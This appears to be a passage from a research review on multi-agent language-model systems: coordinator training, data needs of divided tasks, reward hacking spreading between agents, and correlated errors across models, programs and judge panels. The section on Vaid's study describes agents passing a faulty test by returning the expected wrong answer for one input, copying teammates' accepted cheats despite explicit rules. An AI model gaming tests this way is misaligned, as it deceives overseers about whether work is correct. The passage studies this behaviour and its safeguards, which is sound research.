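*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 84 methods, systems and benchmarks. The survey's clearest public example of a trained coordinator is Kimi, whose developer, the Chinese company Moonshot, reports teams of up to 300 agents and 4,000 coordinated steps. OpenAI and Anthropic offer coding tools that run several agents at once, but as of May 2026 neither company had said publicly whether it trains the agents to coordinate. Zhang found no method that explicitly trains the decision of when a team should stop.

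A coordinator can only use what the other agents report. It can learn to ask for complete reports, much as the structured discussion in HiddenBench did, but it cannot recover a fact that another agent has discarded. Mao and colleagues' memory system gives an idea of how much this matters. Its accuracy was 7 to 12 points lower when the extraction agent was left untrained than when all three agents were trained. Leaving the retrieval agent untrained lowered accuracy by 2 to 7 points, although that agent produces the answer.

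Kim and colleagues found something similar when they mixed stronger and weaker models from the same company on the web research task. For all three companies' models, teams with strong workers and a weak coordinator did better than the reverse. This favours training the workers if they are the weaker part. But none of these studies trained the same team both ways, so we cannot tell from them how much a designer loses by training the coordinator alone.

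### How much training data a divided task needs

Su and Wu (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?*, ask when a team of specialised agents can learn from fewer examples than one agent. In their model, a response has K parts, and a different agent writes each part. All the agents see the original request, and each sees the parts written before its own. The subtasks are independent if the total reward is

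(1/K)·Σᵢ rᵢ(x, yᵢ),

where x is the request, yᵢ is part i, and rᵢ is the reward for that part. They are dependent if rᵢ also depends on the earlier parts.

The hardest subtask largely determines how many examples the team needs if the subtasks are independent, but the numbers needed for each subtask add up if they depend on one another. Suppose three agents each learn one part of a report, and the parts take about 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 examples to learn. If the parts are independent, about 5,000 complete reports are enough, because each report is an example for all three agents. If the parts depend on one another, the team may need about 8,000, which shrinks its advantage over a single agent.

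A designer can also treat dependent subtasks as if they were independent. The agents then need fewer examples to learn, but they learn to maximise a slightly wrong reward. Su and Wu show that this can still be worthwhile if that reward is close to the true one. A report might be acceptable if its parts differ in style, but not if its conclusion contradicts the evidence.

The analysis concerns the number of examples, not the best performance a team can reach. It also assumes that each part has its own reward, which is often the hardest thing to provide. In the memory system, adding such rewards produced a good part of the gain from joint training.

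### Cheating that spreads between agents

Companies usually test a model alone before they put it in a team. The test measures how the model acts on the inputs it gets in that setting. In a team, the model also reads its teammates' work, so the same decision rule can lead to quite different actions.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, counting each agent once per round. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish the task. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test, for example by returning the expected wrong answer for that one input.

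When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams of 4 or 16, agents could open a record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. The record labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

A large team may therefore cheat often even if its agents rarely cheat when working alone. If each of 16 agents independently has a 7% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one cheats in the first round is 1 − 0.93¹⁶, or about 69%. That cheat passes the visible tests and appears in the record as accepted. If 94% of the agents who see it then cheat, most of the team will cheat in the second round.

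33% of the team agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When single agents received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When team agents saw an empty record but not this sentence, 4 of 68 cheated. A small change to the instructions was enough to make the solo test misleading, even without teammates.

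An agent that sees an accepted cheat in the record gets both a method and apparent permission to use it. To separate the two, Vaid kept the cheat the same and changed the record's description of it. When the record also showed that auditors had later withdrawn the acceptance, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. Apparent permission therefore matters, but most agents copied the cheat even without it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats in the record also cheated.

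Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. On the first problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of those with none.

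The experiments with fixed records are stronger evidence that cheating spreads by example than the comparison between neighbours. That comparison could also reflect some problems being easier to cheat on, which would make both an agent and its neighbours more likely to cheat. Seeing honest teammates fail can also lead agents to cheat, as 14% did after seeing six fail the faulty test, compared with none of those who saw an empty record. All 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule on the second problem, so the habit did not always carry over to new work.

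Warnings helped if they came before the system accepted a cheat. When an honest agent used the team's chat to name the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated after seeing an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% after seeing an accepted one. In the networks, warnings kept the final share at 12% instead of 30%. Vaid recommends that a system accept code only after it passes tests that the agents cannot see. This safeguard, like the file permissions that can stop one agent from passing records to another, does not depend on the agents' behaviour.

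Most of these results come from one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and one kind of task. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so those experiments do not show how often cheating would begin in real teams. The effect of having one accepted cheat in the record varied greatly between models. GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86%, while GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

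This ranking may not hold in other settings. Vaid cites an experiment by Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. The agents in Spera's theorem become unsafe by pooling their abilities, but each of Vaid's agents could have written the cheat alone. Testing an agent alone could detect some of this risk if the tester added a record with an accepted cheat to the agent's files, but the tester would have to guess which examples the agent will meet in its team.

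## Whether separately built models fail independently

Vaid's agents copied mistakes they could see, but models that never communicate can also make the same mistakes. Builders often expect a second model to catch most of the first one's errors if different companies chose the data, architecture and training method, because it seems unlikely that both models would make the same mistake. Researchers have tested this expectation on models as their developers released them.

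### What correlation does to an average

Let M equally good members have errors with mean zero and variance v, and let r be the correlation between any two of them. The variance of their average error contains M variances and M(M − 1) covariances, divided by M²:

[Mv + M(M − 1)rv] / M² = v·(r + (1 − r)/M).

If r is zero, the variance falls to v/M. If r is positive, it can't fall below rv, however large the group is. With 15 members and r = 0.6, the variance is (0.6 + 0.4/15)v, or about 0.63v, the same as for an average of about 1/0.63 = 1.6 independent members. Adding more members could raise this number to at most 1/0.6, or about 1.7. The formula also leaves out any bias that the members share, and averaging doesn't remove it, so if every estimate is 10% too high, the average is too.

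For yes-or-no errors, correlation has a large effect on rare failures. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the rate at which two models with error rates p₁ and p₂ fail together as

p₁p₂ + r·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two safeguards each miss 1% of attacks, as in an earlier example, a correlation of 0.3 between their misses raises the share of attacks that get past both from 0.01% to 0.31%.

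### Programs written to one specification

Engineers faced this problem earlier with ordinary software. In N-version programming, several teams separately write programs to the same specification, and the system uses the majority output. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the project, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on the same million inputs.

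Six programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. With these failure rates, independent programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Being taught at the same university does not explain these shared failures, because each common fault that Knight and Leveson examined appeared in programs from both universities. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different result after rounding.

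Supporters of N-version programming, led by Algirdas Avizienis, objected that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. They cited their own experiment, in which the 82 faults removed from six programs before acceptance included only one identical pair. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answer that different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and that their critics had not tested for independence. They add that a NASA group, which included one of the critics, tested 20 programs developed by a method close to the critics' own and also rejected independence. This seems a strong reply because it directly addresses the objection about method.

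Voting still helped. According to the figures in the reply, a majority of three programs failed on an average of 0.004% of inputs, about 17 times less often than a single program. If failures had been independent, it would have failed more than 600 times less often. *Modelling software design diversity*, a later survey by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), finds clear evidence that diverse programs improve reliability, but no agreement on how much.

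Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already developed a mathematical model of such coincident errors. It uses the difficulty of an input x, which *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* defines as the probability θ(x) that a randomly chosen program fails on it. Two separately written programs both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

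The first term is the rate expected if failures were independent, and the second is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult. Suppose programs fail half the time on 1% of inputs and never on the rest. Each program then fails on 0.5% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.0025% of inputs, but they do so on 0.25%, 100 times as often. Their failures are not independent even if the programmers had no influence on one another and learned from different books, because some inputs are harder for everybody.

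Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment in 2026 with coding agents from five vendors. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), the agents wrote 23 programs in each of three languages, and 48 of the 69 passed the acceptance test. The agents' programs failed less often than the students', but their failures coincided more often than independence would predict. In a million inputs, the expected number of coincident failures was 6 for Pascal, 57 for Python and 6 for Rust, while the actual numbers were 426, 424 and 424.

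### How often language models share mistakes

In the largest comparison of language models, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. For 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. For 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

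More accurate models agreed more often. On HELM, the regression predicts 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy and 74% for two that are each one standard deviation more accurate. Having the same developer adds only about 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face. A shared base architecture, known only for the Hugging Face models, adds 8.

In a simulation, 20 firms hiring for the same job each picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview at any firm. If the firms' choices had been independent, that share would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Some of this overlap may be justified, since accurate models should all reject an unqualified applicant. But the overlap also means that an applicant whom one model wrongly rejects has fewer chances elsewhere.

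*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how such overlap affects a vote. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI and SNLI) or which of two explanations is more plausible (AlphaNLI). The label chosen most often by 100 people counted as correct.

| Questions | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent votes | Majority of nine models | Best single model |
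|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |

Nine independent judges with the same error rates as the models would have reached about 94% accuracy on MNLI. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI questions. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one.

A panel can be useful even when it is equivalent to only a few independent votes. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check product labels for online shops and found an average error correlation of 0.36. The panel was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but it was still more accurate than any single judge.

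*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) reports a vote among 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority was right on 84.3%, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. When models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Manrique and colleagues attribute the failure of the vote to correlated errors, but unequal accuracy probably contributed. The models' accuracy ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%, and every model had one vote, so the weaker ones could outvote the best, as weak detectors can in an unweighted majority. The vote did beat the average model, at 74.6%, and 11 of the 15 models. They also point out that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. This is weak evidence of the models' joint knowledge, because 15 models guessing at random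 among four options would include a right answer 98.7% of the time.

Numerical estimates allow a closer test of the averaging formula, because one model's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 open-weight models 529 questions whose answers people can only estimate. They measured errors on a logarithmic scale, so an answer ten times too high has an error of 1. The correlation between the errors of two answers was 0.59 when the answers came from different models, close to the 0.6 in the earlier example, and 0.91 when they came from the same model.

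Fortuna and Bertalanič found that averaging 30 answers from the same model reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%, because a model's answers to a question tended to err in the same direction. The error would have fallen by 74% to 79% if each model's answers had been too high as often as too low on every question. After they subtracted the model's average error on a question, the remaining errors were almost uncorrelated. This resembles Eckhardt and Lee's model of program failures, in which failures are independent on any given input but correlated across inputs. Three rounds of discussion made the agents agree much more closely but did not reduce the error they shared.

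The models in this November 2026 study have at most 72 billion parameters and ran with extended reasoning switched off. Larger models that reason at length might share less error on such questions, since they can check an estimate in several ways.

### What could cause the overlap

Some questions are harder than others for every model. Kohli tried to remove this effect by grouping the questions by how much the 100 people had disagreed. On MNLI, these groups explained only 7% of the gap between the panel and independent voting, or 14% with a finer grouping. This method may understate the effect of difficulty, because people and models may find different questions hard. A question that all nine models got wrong but people agreed on would count as easy.

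Errors in an answer key can also make models appear to share mistakes. Suppose the key is wrong for 30 of 1,000 questions with four options each. Two models make independent mistakes on 5% of all questions and choose their wrong options at random. On questions where both are marked wrong, they give the same answer 89% of the time, mostly because both were right. Two models that make independent mistakes on half of the questions would agree on only 34% of the questions where both are marked wrong. Errors in answer keys could therefore explain part of Kim and colleagues' finding that accurate models agree more when both are wrong.

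Fortuna and Bertalanič checked their answer key and flagged 5.5% of the questions. Removing these changed the models' average errors by only about 5%, so wrong keys are not the main cause of these errors in their study. They also found that all 15 models tend to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. After they removed this trend, different models' average errors on each question still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69.

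A third possibility is that some wrong answers are more attractive. Several of the hardest questions about Colombian law had "both" or "none" as the right answer, and the models tended to pick a concrete option instead. Other hard questions referred to a document the models did not receive, or to a court ruling too recent for their training data. Models from unrelated companies would probably fail on such questions too.

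Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, control for attractive wrong answers by comparing each pair of models with the other 36 in their study. If the other models usually choose the same wrong option on a question, the pair's agreement there is expected. This isolates agreement specific to the pair, but it also removes any mistake that all 38 models learned from similar text.

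Shared training data is the hardest explanation to test. Developers rarely publish what their models were trained on, so researchers mostly use model family or developer as a substitute. *SynthAVE* found an error correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them, but Fortuna and Bertalanič could not detect a difference. It can also be unclear whether two models were built separately. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although they knew of no public link between the two.

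None of these researchers assigned training data, architectures or developers to models at random. Companies with more computing power may train on more of the same text and also build more accurate models, so the link between accuracy and shared errors does not show that accuracy causes shared errors. A better test would be to train many models on randomly assigned collections of text, then compare the error correlations of pairs trained on the same collection with those of pairs trained on different ones. Architectures could also be assigned at random.

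The models in these studies also usually read the same question, so their errors are unlikely to be conditionally independent. Components with separate sensors or documents might share fewer mistakes, so a correlation of 0.6 measured on a quiz may not hold for such a system. The correlations do not measure the loss from separate design, because the studies have no jointly designed group for comparison.

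### Choosing members that make different mistakes

A builder who cannot change the models can still choose which ones to combine. This is a joint decision about separately built parts, because how much each model helps depends on the others in the group.

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, prove that the best group consists of the most accurate models if errors are independent and each model is equally likely to be wrong whether the right answer is yes or no. When errors are correlated, a different group can be better. They also calculate a limit on how much adding models can help. In their model of correlation, each model has a hidden score for every question and is wrong when the score falls below a threshold. If each model is 80% accurate and the models' scores have a correlation of 0.55, then on about 13% of questions, more than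 half of a very large group will be wrong. No method of combining their answers can reliably correct these errors, because nothing in the answers distinguishes these questions from ones that most models get right.

The selection method starts with the most accurate model, then adds whichever model gives the most new information about the right answer, based on a sample of questions with known answers. On medical questions, the five most accurate models included four from OpenAI and had a combined error of 17.0%. The group chosen by the new method also included models from Alibaba, Moonshot and Google, and had an error of 16.3%. A third method, which favoured accurate models but penalised similar answers, soon added a model with only 66% accuracy, and its error levelled off at about 17.3%.

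Tieman and Markou's method does not need questions with known answers. They collected the models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much smaller two models' responses became when a program compressed them together instead of separately. They then corrected for length and for how often each character occurs. Responses that share more structure compress better together, and Tieman and Markou expected models with such responses to make more of the same mistakes.

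From all 501,942 possible groups of five, they chose the 200 with the most varied responses by this measure. Across ten other benchmarks, majority votes in these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers and 72.4 right answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 wrong and 71.6 right in random groups of similarly accurate models. The gain is small, but the comparison with similarly accurate groups is fairly convincing evidence that the reduced overlap caused it.

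Both methods gain about one percentage point, and a difference in accuracy between models can easily outweigh that gain. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested 4,928 mixed teams of five models. A team's error depended almost entirely on its members' average error and hardly at all on how much their errors overlapped. No mixed team was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model.

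Choosing models from different families is a cruder way to reduce overlap. Gorbett and colleagues tested it with probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to judge whether a claim is true. With one type of probe, pairs from different families had an error correlation of 0.26 instead of 0.36, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

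Their formula shows why accuracy matters so much. If both models have an error rate of 20%, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the rate at which both fail from 9.8% to 8.2%. Lowering both error rates to 17% while the correlation stays at 0.36 reduces it to 8.0%. A builder should therefore compare candidate pairs by how often both fail, not by correlation alone.

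That comparison becomes impractical when failures are extremely rare. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot establish independence at the level of reliability life-critical software requires. If two safeguards are supposed to fail together only once in a billion uses, a million tests without a joint failure could not rule out a rate thousands of times higher.
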